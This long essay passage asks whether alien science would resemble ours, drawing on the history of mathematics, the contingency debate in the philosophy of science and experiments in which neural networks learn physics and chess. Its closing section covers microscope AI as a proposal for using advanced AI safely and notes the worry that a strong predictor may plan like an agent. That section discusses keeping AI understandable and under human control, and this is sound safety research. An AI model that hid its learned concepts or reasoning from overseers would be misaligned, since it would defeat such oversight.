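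Swartz lists the Pythagorean theorem among the things that humans need not have discovered. That is hard to believe of people who measured land and built with right angles, since so many of them found it. But they wanted it for different reasons. Indian priests needed it to change an altar's shape while keeping its area the same, and had no use for Euclid's axioms. People can therefore know the same theorem but have different ideas of what counts as a proof.

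The third case is more advanced. Around 1400, Madhava and his followers in Kerala, in southern India, found that

π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …

James Gregory and Gottfried Leibniz found the same series in Europe in the early 1670s. It approaches π very slowly, and the first four terms give only 2.895. The Kerala mathematicians also corrected for stopping after *n* terms by adding or subtracting *n*/(4*n*² + 1) from the sum for π/4. With four terms, adding 4/65 to that sum brings the estimate of π to 3.1414.

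Some historians have suggested that Jesuit missionaries brought the series to Europe, but nobody has found a document to prove it. Even without the Jesuits, the two groups shared some of the same earlier mathematics. Indian astronomers had developed the sine from Greek work on circles, and Europeans later got both the sine and their numerals from India through Arabic books.

The Europeans went on to build calculus, a general method for finding rates of change and areas that treats the two as inverse operations. The Kerala mathematicians seem to have had no such general method. They worked mainly on the circle because they wanted accurate sines for astronomy. The same series therefore appeared in two rather different bodies of mathematics.

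All three cases are biased because historians of mathematics notice what they recognise. They are more likely to find a Maya zero than a Maya idea unlike anything in a modern textbook.

### Learning from the Greeks and from the Maya

SETI researchers have also used history to argue that people can learn from a message without being able to reply. When Finney worked with them at NASA in the 1980s, they told him that Europeans had already learned from the ancient Greeks in this way.

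Finney and Bentley show how much help the Europeans had in recovering Greek learning. Byzantine scholars never stopped reading the Greek texts, and Muslim scholars translated many of them into Arabic. Jewish scholars made most of the Latin translations of Aristotle that came from Islamic Sicily and Spain, and Thomas Aquinas commissioned others directly from the Greek. At every stage somebody knew both languages. Finney and Bentley call the people involved "close cultural cousins" and think the Maya are a better comparison.

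Scholars understood Maya numbers and dates fairly early. A dot stands for one and a bar for five, and the calendar follows the Sun, Moon and Venus. This success may have delayed the rest of the decipherment by encouraging the belief that the other signs also stood for ideas, with no connection to speech. Some people mistook the sixteen kings carved on an altar at Copán for a congress of astronomers.

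In 1952 the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov showed that Maya signs stood for syllables and parts of words. Scholars could then read them with the help of living Mayan languages, and found that most of the texts were about rulers and their wars. Etruscan has no living relatives. Scholars can pronounce its more than 10,000 funerary inscriptions, but according to the archaeologist Michael Coe, whom Finney and Bentley follow, nobody has translated the language.

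Finney first presented this comparison at a conference in Jerusalem in 1994, where members of the audience lectured him about prime numbers. Their objection had some merit, because the Maya carved their monuments for other Maya, whereas the sender of an interstellar message would be trying to help strangers understand it. Reddick decoded Busch's message without knowing any language it was written in. But the Maya case does support Finney's main worry, because scholars who started from the arithmetic they shared with the Maya could read little else in the texts for a century.

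### Could physics have done without quarks?

Modern physics developed in one connected community and spread from there. No isolated society developed it independently, as the Maya did with zero, so people who ask whether it was inevitable have to argue about what could have happened.

Weinberg (1996), in *Sokal's Hoax*, says that the laws of physics are real in much the same sense as rocks, and that creatures on a distant planet will have discovered the same laws. His evidence is that physicists of every nation understand these laws in the same way. *The Science Wars* (Boughn, 2023) includes an imagined exchange with an opponent that raises the obvious objection that these physicists have all been talking to one another. Boughn, a physicist, expects extraterrestrials to predict the same phenomena as we do, because distant matter behaves like matter here, but he declines to say that they would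 have the same laws.

Weinberg made a better argument two months later, when The New York Review of Books printed letters from his critics. The historian Norton Wise wrote that nobody doubts that Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism work, and that the question is whether other valid accounts were available. Weinberg accepted this as a good test. He allowed that physicists can rewrite the equations or derive them from a deeper theory, but said that Maxwell's equations follow from every valid account of the same phenomena. This is a strong claim about the theories people have tried, though a contingentist can still say that people have tried very few.

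Andrew Pickering, who trained as a physicist before turning to the study of science, made the best-known case for contingency in *Constructing Quarks* (1984). In the 1970s physicists adopted the theory that protons and neutrons are made of smaller particles called quarks. They also changed their equipment, partly replacing bubble chambers, in which particles leave visible tracks, with new kinds of detector. Pickering thinks they could have kept the older physics and machines and been just as successful.

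In a later talk, *Science, Contingency and Ontology* (2009), Pickering allows that some results hold for everyone. William Perkin patented a recipe for a mauve dye in 1856, and Pickering believes that any being in the universe who mixed those chemicals would get the dye. But he thinks there are indefinitely many such reliable results. Which ones people find depends on their equipment and what they want, so beings who didn't want a dye would probably never find mauve.

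This is convincing about recipes but not about theories, because a single theory can cover many recipes. Two chemists who had discovered different dyes could explain both with the same atomic theory. Pickering also mentions two physicists, Giacomo Morpurgo and William Fairbank, who searched for isolated quarks with different apparatus and reached opposite conclusions. Later searches have found no isolated quarks, which makes it more likely that one of the two was mistaken than that both had found a workable physics.

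### What would count as a real alternative

Hacking (2000), in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, tries to make the dispute precise. Suppose some of our results are correct. Would any successful investigation of roughly the same subject at least implicitly contain them? To show that the answer is no, a contingentist needs an alternative science that meets two conditions:

1. It is as successful as ours, by standards that developed along with it.
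2. It is not equivalent to ours in any clear sense.

Hacking suggests measuring success by whether new theories keep the confirmed predictions of old ones and add to them. He does not require an alternative science to have the same successes as ours. He cites a 1998 report by researchers in Georgia that the placenta makes an enzyme that seems to stop the mother's immune system from rejecting the fetus. An equally good immunology might never have studied this enzyme. But if "equally good" means offering every treatment we might base on the enzyme, no alternative could qualify without studying it, and inevitabilists would be right by definition.

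He sees the same danger in the claim that anyone who measures the speed of light will get 186,000 miles per second. Ole Rømer's seventeenth-century observations of a moon of Jupiter gave about 140,000. If we reply that Rømer would have got our answer with our instruments and no mistakes, the claim becomes almost empty. Inevitabilists can make a stronger case by pointing to Léon Foucault, who got about 185,000 in 1862 using a rotating mirror in a laboratory. When such different methods agree, that is evidence that the answer does not depend on the method.

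Physicists usually respond to contingentists by demanding that they produce the alternative. In *State of the field*, Kinzel considers how contingentists might answer. They can point to theories that scientists abandoned early, such as W. F. R. Weldon's approach to heredity, which competed with Mendel's genetics around 1900. But nobody knows what Weldon's approach would have become. Contingentists can also reject the demand as unfair, because a rival physics would need thousands of people, decades of work and its own machines. Kinzel replies that the more the imagined history differs from ours, the less we can learn about it from our own history.

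In *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, Aylward would drop the demand and argue about particular cases instead, which seems sensible. The lack of a rival physics doesn't prove that one is impossible, but it is a good reason not to be confident that one is possible.

On a scale from 1 (strong inevitabilist) to 5 (strong contingentist), Hacking gives himself a 2. He thinks that history determines which questions make sense to people, but that once people have a clear question and a way to answer it, the world determines the answer. An equally successful science could therefore have different results from ours, though not contradictory ones. Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, objects to the scale because people who call themselves contingentists disagree about what could have been different.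 Hacking, for example, thinks the questions could have been different, while Pickering thinks the things that physicists believe in could have been.

If Hacking is right, two civilizations could check each other's answers, though neither would have thought of the other's questions. This is close to Rescher's view that civilizations are guaranteed to reach the same answers only if they ask the same questions.

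### Newton and the sonata

Swartz goes further than Hacking. He extends his comparison of Newton with Beethoven to other intelligent beings, and no more expects them to have our physics than to have written the *Waldstein* sonata. People had watched things fall for thousands of years, but Swartz says nobody before Newton imagined that the Earth also accelerates towards the falling object. Newton was a sickly child, and Swartz thinks modern science might never have developed if Newton had died young.

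Inevitabilists often reply that scientists keep making the same discovery at the same time. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Carl Friedrich Gauss and Nikolai Lobachevsky both developed non-Euclidean geometries. Swartz objects that Leibniz did not also invent Newton's mechanics, and that if the new geometries had been obvious, someone would have found them in the first century BC instead of the nineteenth century AD.

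Apparently independent discoveries are little proof that a discovery was inevitable, because the discoverers had usually read the same books. Three botanists are said to have rediscovered Mendel's laws independently in 1900, but Kinzel reports the historian Gregory Radick's finding that all three had come across Mendel's work earlier.

Comparing Newton with Beethoven is still misleading. By 1684 Robert Hooke, Edmond Halley and Christopher Wren all suspected that the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance, and Halley asked Newton what orbit such a pull would produce. There is no sign that other composers were similarly close to writing Beethoven's *Waldstein* sonata. Astronomers can also check their theories against the planets' motions, while composers have nothing comparable to check their work against.

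The long time humans took to discover Newton's mechanics is also weaker evidence against inevitability than it looks. Suppose a civilization interested in such questions has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of discovering his mechanics each year. It will probably take a very long time, but it has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding within 10,000 years. This calculation assumes that the civilization stays interested, which Swartz could reasonably dispute.

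### Mass without kilograms

Swartz also doubts that we would recognise an alien version of Newton's mechanics, because it might not use our concept of mass. He quotes James Clerk Maxwell, who pointed out in the nineteenth century that physicists can define a body's mass by how strongly it attracts other things, instead of treating mass as a fundamental quantity alongside length and time.

According to Newton, the acceleration *a* that a body causes at a distance *r* from its centre is proportional to its mass *M* divided by *r*². If we choose the unit of mass so that the two are equal, then

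*M* = *ar*².

An acceleration is a length divided by a time squared, and multiplying it by the square of a length gives L³T⁻². Mass now needs no unit of its own. Things near the Earth's surface accelerate at 9.8 m/s², about 6.37 × 10⁶ metres from its centre, so the Earth's mass is

9.8 × (6.37 × 10⁶)² ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ m³/s².

This number, *M*, is enough to predict how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth. With the Moon's distance *r* at 3.84 × 10⁸ metres, the formula 2π√(*r*³/*M*) gives about 27.4 days, compared with the true figure of 27.3.

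So an alien astronomer could calculate orbits without anything like a kilogram, but would still be using Newton's theory in different units. Dividing by the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in our units, turns 4 × 10¹⁴ into Earth's familiar mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and every prediction stays the same. The example therefore fails Hacking's second condition. It also still uses mass, since each body has a number that measures its pull. Swartz thinks aliens might calculate orbits without our concepts of mass, length or time, but he doesn't say how.

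The two definitions might still affect what people find surprising. Mass measures both how strongly a body attracts others and how hard it is to get moving. Someone who defined it by attraction would have to discover that a body with twice the pull is also twice as hard to push. Someone who started with pushing would have to discover the same link from the other direction, so both would end up with the same knowledge.

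If aliens sent us a list of masses in unfamiliar units, it might confuse us at first. But the Sun has about 1,047 times the mass of Jupiter in any units, so we could recognise the ratio.

### Two versions of quantum mechanics

Swartz's best example is two quantum theories, Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics (1925) and Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics (1926). He imagines one planet with only the first theory and another with only the second. If the inhabitants exchanged their physics, he thinks, neither side would understand the other's or even recognise it as mathematics.

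He doesn't mention that the two versions are equivalent, as Schrödinger argued within months. Each of Schrödinger's waves is a sum of certain standard waves, as a musical sound is a sum of pure tones, so a list of how much of each standard wave it contains describes it completely. Anything that changes the wave also changes the list, and Heisenberg's matrices are tables that record how much of each standard wave turns into each of the others.

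This helps Weinberg more than Swartz, because two physicists who used different mathematics and pictured atoms differently had found the same theory. They were not very independent, however, since both were trying to explain the same experiments and both knew Niels Bohr's earlier theory of the atom. Swartz also has a point about the difficulty of recognizing a shared theory. Schrödinger said that Heisenberg's method had repelled him, even though the two men shared a language. The connection between two planets' theories would exist, but their scientists might take far longer to find it.

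A later version of quantum mechanics is more useful to contingentists. In the usual account, an electron has no definite position until someone measures it. In 1952 David Bohm published a version that makes the same predictions. In his version the electron always has a definite position, but particles can affect each other instantly over any distance. Martin discusses the physicist and philosopher James Cushing's argument that physicists could reasonably have chosen Bohm's version, and that they didn't partly because of historical accident.

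Bohm's version of quantum mechanics is hardly a rival by Weinberg's test, since it contains Schrödinger's equation. But if people on Earth can agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether electrons always have definite positions, two civilizations could also agree about results without agreeing about what the world contains.

### One species and one planet

All of this evidence comes from a single species, so it cannot show whether the Maya and the Babylonians agreed because of the world they studied, the way human brains work, or both.

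Historical evidence is also weakest for the physics that matters most to the debate, the kind needed to build a radio telescope. Different peoples discovered zero and the right-triangle theorem with little or no contact, but by the time anyone wrote down Maxwell's equations, physicists in many countries were reading the same journals, so we have only one case of that physics being developed.

Proving that human science had to develop as it did would not settle whether extraterrestrials would share it. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* points out that a different and equally successful alien science might be possible even if humans could never have arrived at it, because they lacked the resources or started from the wrong place. Testing this would require restarting science with different inquirers as well as different circumstances. Nobody can do that with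 human history, but researchers can do something similar by training a computer program many times.

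## What machines find when they learn physics and games from data

The programs in such experiments are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little to reduce the network's errors. Researchers can create a new learner by changing only the seed, the number that determines the random start. They can be surer that the new learner has had no contact with the previous one than historians can be about mathematicians in Kerala and Europe.

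The best systems for this purpose learn from raw observations, such as videos, or by playing a game against themselves. Language models are less suitable because they may have picked up our concepts from human writing. But people still choose every system's data, goal and architecture (the layout of its calculations), so two runs may agree because of those choices or because of the world they both learned from.

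### Counting the variables in a video

State variables are the quantities that together specify the condition of a physical system at a given moment. A pendulum has two, its angle and its angular velocity, which is how fast the angle is changing. A double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first, has four.

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to find such variables from video alone. They filmed or simulated nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. They trained a network to compress two frames into a much shorter list of numbers and predict the next two frames from that list.

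The short list was still longer than necessary, so they estimated how many independent variables it contained by counting neighbours. If points lie along a line, doubling the search distance around one of them doubles the number of neighbours. On a surface, the number quadruples, and with *d* variables it grows by a factor of 2*ᵈ*. They then trained a second network to compress the list to the estimated number of variables.

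According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the estimated number of variables for the double pendulum was 4.7, which the researchers thought close enough to the correct answer of 4. They also tried systems for which nobody knew the answer, and got 8 variables for an air dancer (the inflatable figure that waves outside car showrooms), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire.

Hod Lipson, who directed the laboratory, had always wondered whether intelligent aliens would have discovered the same laws of physics or would describe the universe differently. His team restarted the program several times to see whether it would find the same variables. It found the same number each time, but the variables were different. In the double pendulum, two of the four variables roughly matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with every velocity, energy and combination they could think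 of, but found no good match.

Those two variables may be less foreign than they sound. Chen and colleagues also trained a small network to calculate the familiar quantities from all four variables together. Its errors were about 10 degrees for each angle and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two angular velocities. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the variables contained much of the usual information in a mixed-up form.

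The count relied on some human physics. Chen and colleagues rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so 4.7 would become 4 instead of 5. The even-number rule doesn't suit every system, since *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) gives three variables for the swirling wake behind a cylinder in a moving fluid.

### Two numbers, but which two?

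A weight bouncing on a spring shows why the number of variables should stay the same even when the variables themselves change. In units where the weight's mass and the frequency of its motion are both 1, its energy is half of its position squared plus half of its momentum squared. If its position is 3 and its momentum is 4, the energy is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5.

Another physicist might instead record the amplitude, which is the furthest the weight gets from the middle, and the phase, an angle that measures how far the weight is through its cycle. The amplitude is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the energy is 5²/2, again 12.5. A quarter of a cycle later, the first physicist records position 4 and momentum −3. The second records the same amplitude and a phase 90 degrees further on, and both still calculate an energy of 12.5.

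Each physicist needs both numbers. A weight at position 3 might be moving out or coming back, and a weight with amplitude 5 might be anywhere between −5 and 5. A third number would be redundant, because either pair is enough to calculate everything else about the weight. Any complete description therefore needs exactly two variables, but physicists can choose different pairs.

Some choices are much more awkward. Let *v* be the momentum and *u* the position plus the cube of the momentum. If the position is 3 and the momentum is 4, then *u* is 3 + 64 = 67 and *v* is 4. Subtracting 64 from 67 still gives the position. But the formula for the energy becomes ((*u* − *v*³)² + *v*²)/2, and someone who saw only a list of *u* and *v* values might take a long time to recognize a spring. Chen and colleagues' training did not discourage variables like these, so it is unsurprising that every restart produced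 a different set.

Two numbers can be combined into one by alternating their digits. For example, 3.14 and 4.27 become 34.1247, from which anyone can recover both. But a small change in either number can make this code jump. If the first number rises from 2.99 to 3.00, the code goes from 24.9297 to 34.0207. Brouwer proved in 1911 that a code without jumps needs at least as many numbers as the original. Networks like Chen and colleagues' cannot produce jumps, because their outputs change gradually with their inputs. Aliens would also have a good reason to avoid jumps, since the slightest measurement error could ruin the code.

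### When the textbook variables come back

Later researchers got more familiar variables by requiring more than accurate predictions. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* compares two versions of the method. Without extra constraints, the learned variables were highly disorganised and could take very different values at neighbouring moments in a motion. Requiring the variables to change smoothly over time produced orderly paths for the same systems.

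The network in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) compresses a short video clip into a few numbers, compresses the next clip in the same way, and learns to predict the second set of numbers from the first. Martini and colleagues point out that Newton's laws predict an object's position and velocity, not the next frame of a film. Because their network doesn't have to predict pixels either, it can ignore anything in the picture that is irrelevant to the motion.

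They tested it on real videos of a pendulum, and it used two variables. Physicists can draw every state of a pendulum as a point on a flat map. The point's direction from the centre gives the pendulum's angle, and its distance from the centre gives the angular velocity plus a constant. The learned map matched this one, except that it was rotated and reflected.

This is good evidence that our choice of variables for a pendulum is not merely a human habit. Anyone who wants a few gradually changing numbers whose present values predict their later ones has some reason to arrive at something like angle and angular velocity, and such numbers would be useful on any planet. But Martini and colleagues built the preference for such numbers into the network. They made it describe earlier and later clips in the same terms and predict a small change from one moment to the next, as the laws of motion do.

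Researchers can also bring human concepts in at the end. *LyTimeT* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025), a later method from Lipson's group, uses correlations to select the most physically meaningful of the variables that a network has learned. This makes the results easier to use, but we should expect the selected variables to resemble human physics, because they were chosen for that resemblance.

### Do two AI scientists agree?

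The spring's two descriptions differ only in their variables. Physicists also have two standard ways of writing the laws of motion, each with a single formula that determines the whole motion. The Hamiltonian is the energy of motion plus the stored energy, written in terms of position and momentum. The Lagrangian is the energy of motion minus the stored energy, written in terms of position and velocity. For the spring at position 3 with momentum 4, the energy of motion is 8 and the stored energy is 4.5, so the Hamiltonian is 12.5 and the Lagrangian is 3.5. Each has its own method for calculating the acceleration, and both give −3.

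Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built a network that could learn either. Tegmark is the same researcher who expects all inquirers to share the same equations. For each physical system, part of the network learns a separate formula from positions and velocities. A fixed layer then calculates the formula's slope in each direction and combines these slopes into 172 possible terms. A final layer, shared by all the systems, weights the terms and adds them up to predict the acceleration.

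They trained up to 1,000 of these networks, which differed only in their random seeds. They started each network on a spring, then added a pendulum, gravity, a spring moving close to the speed of light, and finally two invented systems. A perfect theory of the first spring needs only one term, but one network trained on it alone used 42 significant terms. The average number of significant terms fell as more systems were added. Some networks failed when a new system was added, and a few of these recovered after the addition of an even harder one.

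Fu and colleagues classified each network's theory by checking whether its formula added the two kinds of energy (Hamiltonian) or subtracted one from the other (Lagrangian). With only the spring or the pendulum, more than 90 per cent of the networks had Hamiltonian theories. From gravity onwards, they shifted towards the Lagrangian type. The networks remained spread out, with some near the border between the two types. Fu and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title, with some caveats.

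Some of the agreement among the networks comes from how the researchers measured it. In one test, they reduced each network's 172 terms to the single combination that varied most, then compared 50 networks and found that most matched closely. But for the simpler systems, according to an appendix, that combination is mainly the true acceleration. Every accurate network has to produce the acceleration, so networks with quite different theories could pass this test.

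The shift to the Lagrangian is also less impressive than it seems, because the networks received velocities, whereas a Hamiltonian needs momentum. Momentum is proportional to velocity for a slow weight but not near the speed of light, so no accurate Hamiltonian theory was available for the hardest systems. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose letting future networks choose their own variables. The lack of momentum data may not fully explain the shift, because it began with gravity, where velocity would still have served as momentum.

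Above all, the architecture contained most of the physics before training began. Human mathematicians took about a century after Newton to think of deriving motion from the slopes of a single formula, and every network started with that idea. The experiment is like giving a thousand students the same 172 building blocks and finding that they build similar houses. It does show that more evidence reduces the number of theories that fit, as believers in convergence expect. But even if the networks had remained split between Hamiltonians and Lagrangians, they would not have produced two rival sciences, since physicists can convert one into the other for systems like these.

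### Perfect orbits and five laws of gravity

A network might predict motion well without any concept of force, much as Babylonian scribes predicted eclipses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained the transformer, which had 109 million weights, to predict each next position. Its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

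They then tested whether the transformer had learned Newton's law of gravity, in which the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. They trained it a little more on some of the true forces and had it predict the rest. This should have been easy if it already used something like force to predict orbits, but its predictions were poor.

They next looked for the law behind those predictions with symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. Three left out distance. A simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

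Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how this can happen. Networks trained to predict legal moves often misplaced pieces when reconstructing the board, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the real one. Training had rewarded the networks only for predicting legal moves, and they had retained roughly as much information about the board as they needed for that.

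The five laws of gravity from Vafa and colleagues' transformer were wrong and contradicted one another, so the transformer is not an example of an alternative physics, let alone one as successful as ours. It does show that a learner can be excellent at one kind of prediction without having the concept that humans use to explain it.

### Kepler or Newton

The transformer may have failed to find the force because it did not need it, but Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the set-up was partly to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided space into 7,000 slots in each direction and given every slot its own label, so the untrained network had no information about which slots were neighbours. Even after training, its map of which slots lay close together was distorted, which made it hard to find a law that depends on distance.

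Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers ordinary coordinates instead, and added small random errors to the training data so that the networks learned to recover from mistakes. The predictions improved, but Newton's force still did not appear clearly until they shortened the network's memory to the last two positions.

Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's law. Over a short time step,

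next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. A network with no other information has to work out that pull. A network that remembers a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

Liu and colleagues tested how well a weighted sum of the networks' internal numbers could reproduce the force and the dimensions of the ellipse. In networks with a memory of two positions, the force scored about 0.999 and the ellipse about 0.9. When the memory was extended to a hundred positions, the force fell to about 0.9 and the ellipse rose to about 0.998. So the same architecture, trained on the same orbits, could come to rely on either Newton's concepts or Kepler's, depending on how much of the past it could use.

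The two kinds of network differ in much the same way as the two physicists with the spring. Position and momentum describe the weight on the spring at one instant, as Newton's method describes a planet, while amplitude describes the weight's whole cycle, as an ellipse describes a whole orbit. For a single planet orbiting a sun, anyone can convert one description into the other.

The difference matters when a second large planet comes close, because the orbit is then no longer an ellipse but the law of force still holds. Liu and colleagues suspect that Newton's version would therefore predict unfamiliar cases better, though they did not test this. Kepler's version made better predictions on the familiar cases, because errors average out over a hundred positions but not over two. A civilization that only wanted to forecast undisturbed orbits might therefore have no reason to look for forces,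 while one that launched spacecraft would have a very good reason.

They could find force and the ellipse inside the networks only because they already knew what to look for, and much of this research has the same limit. If a third network had relied on a quantity that no physicist has named, the same test would have shown only that the network used neither force nor the ellipse.

### Human ideas in a machine that never saw a human game

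Chess allows a different comparison, because people have written down what they know about it for centuries. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any human. Its network estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising, and a search through possible continuations then refines the choice of move.

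McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested the network for well over a hundred human chess concepts, from whether the king is in check to how freely the pieces can move. They used the kind of simple test that Liu and colleagues later used on orbits. They could recover many of the concepts at least partly, though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Many became much easier to detect after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

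AlphaZero's development differed from the history of human chess, however. Early in its training it tried different openings from those of early human players, and a wider variety of them. As it improved, its network also came to correspond less closely to some human concepts, such as the way a conventional chess program scores threats. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report a similar pattern within another strong chess network (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025). They could detect human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones, which are closer to its choice of move. The deeper layers may use concepts we lack, or they may have discarded information no longer needed to choose a move.

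These results are encouraging for people who expect convergence, but chess is a human invention. Anyone who plays by our rules has to care about king safety, because losing the king ends the game.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that humans did not already have, using a method that did not require knowing in advance what to look for. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a pattern of activity in its network that was stronger throughout the preferred line. Each pattern was a candidate AI-discovered concept.

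Most candidate concepts were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn by training on a few positions that illustrated them, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Then they kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

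They then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
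| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move left the black king slightly exposed, which later allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, trading nine points for six by the usual count. Players know each idea separately, but the combination surprised the grandmaster, who called part of a similar plan "not natural".

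Four people are too few to prove much, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters might also have simply learned to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players. A comparison group that studied equally strange puzzles unrelated to the concepts would have helped to show whether learning the concepts caused the improvement.

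The experiment still comes closer than anything else in this debate to testing Rescher's claim that people might learn an alien science that nobody could explain to them. The grandmasters learned each concept from examples, without a name or definition, as Rescher's Galen would have had to learn about bacteria by looking through a microscope. But they shared a board, a set of rules and a goal with the machine, so they had much more information to work from than the readers of an extraterrestrial message would.

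### What recurs and what varies

Neural networks given the same training may still differ internally if their earlier training differed. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes 20 pairs of networks whose members had different training histories and then received the same further training. Their accuracy was then about equal, at 98.6 and 98.5 per cent, but they still gave different answers to about 3 per cent of examples, and their internal representations remained measurably different. Rescher would expect something like this, since he thinks the order in which people encounter questions affects the science they end up with.

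| Study | What the researchers changed | What stayed much the same | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Random start | Number of variables | The variables |
| Fu and colleagues | Random start | Predicted accelerations, in the networks that succeeded | Weights of the terms, and sometimes the type of theory |
| Liu and colleagues | Length of memory | Ability to predict orbits | Force or ellipse |
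| *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* | Training history | Accuracy | Internal representations |

The features that recur are mostly those a learner must get right to succeed at its task. Where several descriptions would work equally well, the one it finds depends on the random start, the training history or the architecture. The method matters too. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) ran a new method ten times on each system and compared it with an older one. The older method's models differed qualitatively from run to run, much more than the new method's did. When allowed one variable too many, the new method mainly added a redundant variable and described essentially the same motion.

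Some of the variation is only a difference in labels, and physicists can remove it. *Physics from Video* (2026) treats a learned variable as a smooth relabelling of the true one, like a ruler with a stretched or bent scale, and examines which facts about the motion the relabelling leaves unchanged. The paper notes that this assumption is hard to check from the pixels alone. *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video* (2026) separates the numbers in a law that depend on the scale from combinations that do not.

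A slightly irregular spring shows the difference. Suppose its acceleration at position *x* is −*x* − 6*x*² − 4*x*³. A second observer uses a unit of length half as long, so the position values are twice as large, and finds −*x* − 3*x*² − *x*³. The two laws look different but describe the same motion. If each observer ignores the minus signs, squares the second coefficient and divides by the third, the first gets 36/4 and the second gets 9/1, which both equal 9. They could compare that number without knowing each other's units.

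## How far AI systems resemble extraterrestrial minds

People who look inside a trained AI system often don't know what its quantities describe, whereas the two observers of the spring both know that they are describing a moving weight, even though they use different units. One proposal for using advanced AI safely will fail if people can't find out what these quantities describe, and some researchers now compare this problem to understanding extraterrestrials.

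### Using AI as a microscope

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a proposal called microscope AI. The post is based on discussions with Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks. Researchers would train a network to predict data, look inside it to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Olah thought this might be safer than building agents, which take actions in the world and which many people expect the most powerful AI systems to be. Hubinger contrasts the proposal with Google Translate, which gives users translations but doesn't teach them what it has learned about languages. Microscope AI would let them read that knowledge directly.

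Suppose a network learns to predict from blood tests who will develop a certain disease. If doctors could find out which early sign it relies on, they could look for that sign themselves. But if they couldn't explain it in terms a human can learn, they would have to keep running the network and trusting its answers. Microscope AI therefore depends on whether humans can understand the concepts an AI discovers.

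Olah had noticed in a few image-recognition networks that the better ones tended to have clearer concepts. He guessed that weaker networks lack the capacity to fully express the concepts they need. He hypothesized that the trend would continue until about human level, after which the concepts would still be crisp but "quite alien". He also thought that a complete translation of a network into readable code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system.

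*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), also by Hubinger, raises two other problems. A network that can predict what a clever agent would do may have to work out good plans itself, so predicting and acting may not be clearly separate. A better-informed human is still too slow to control a robot's fingers or make millions of small decisions.

Researchers can already do a limited version of this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that most scientists have no access to it, because it requires a rare combination of skills in machine learning, interpretability and the science in question. *Glyph* (2026) applies the idea to hospital data. Of the concepts it drew from radiology reports and linked to future disease, 88.6 per cent passed an automated test of whether a description captured them. *Glyph* describes the high rate as expected, because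 the concepts came from text in which doctors had already described what they saw. A network trained on raw scans would be a harder test.

### What a network has instead of senses

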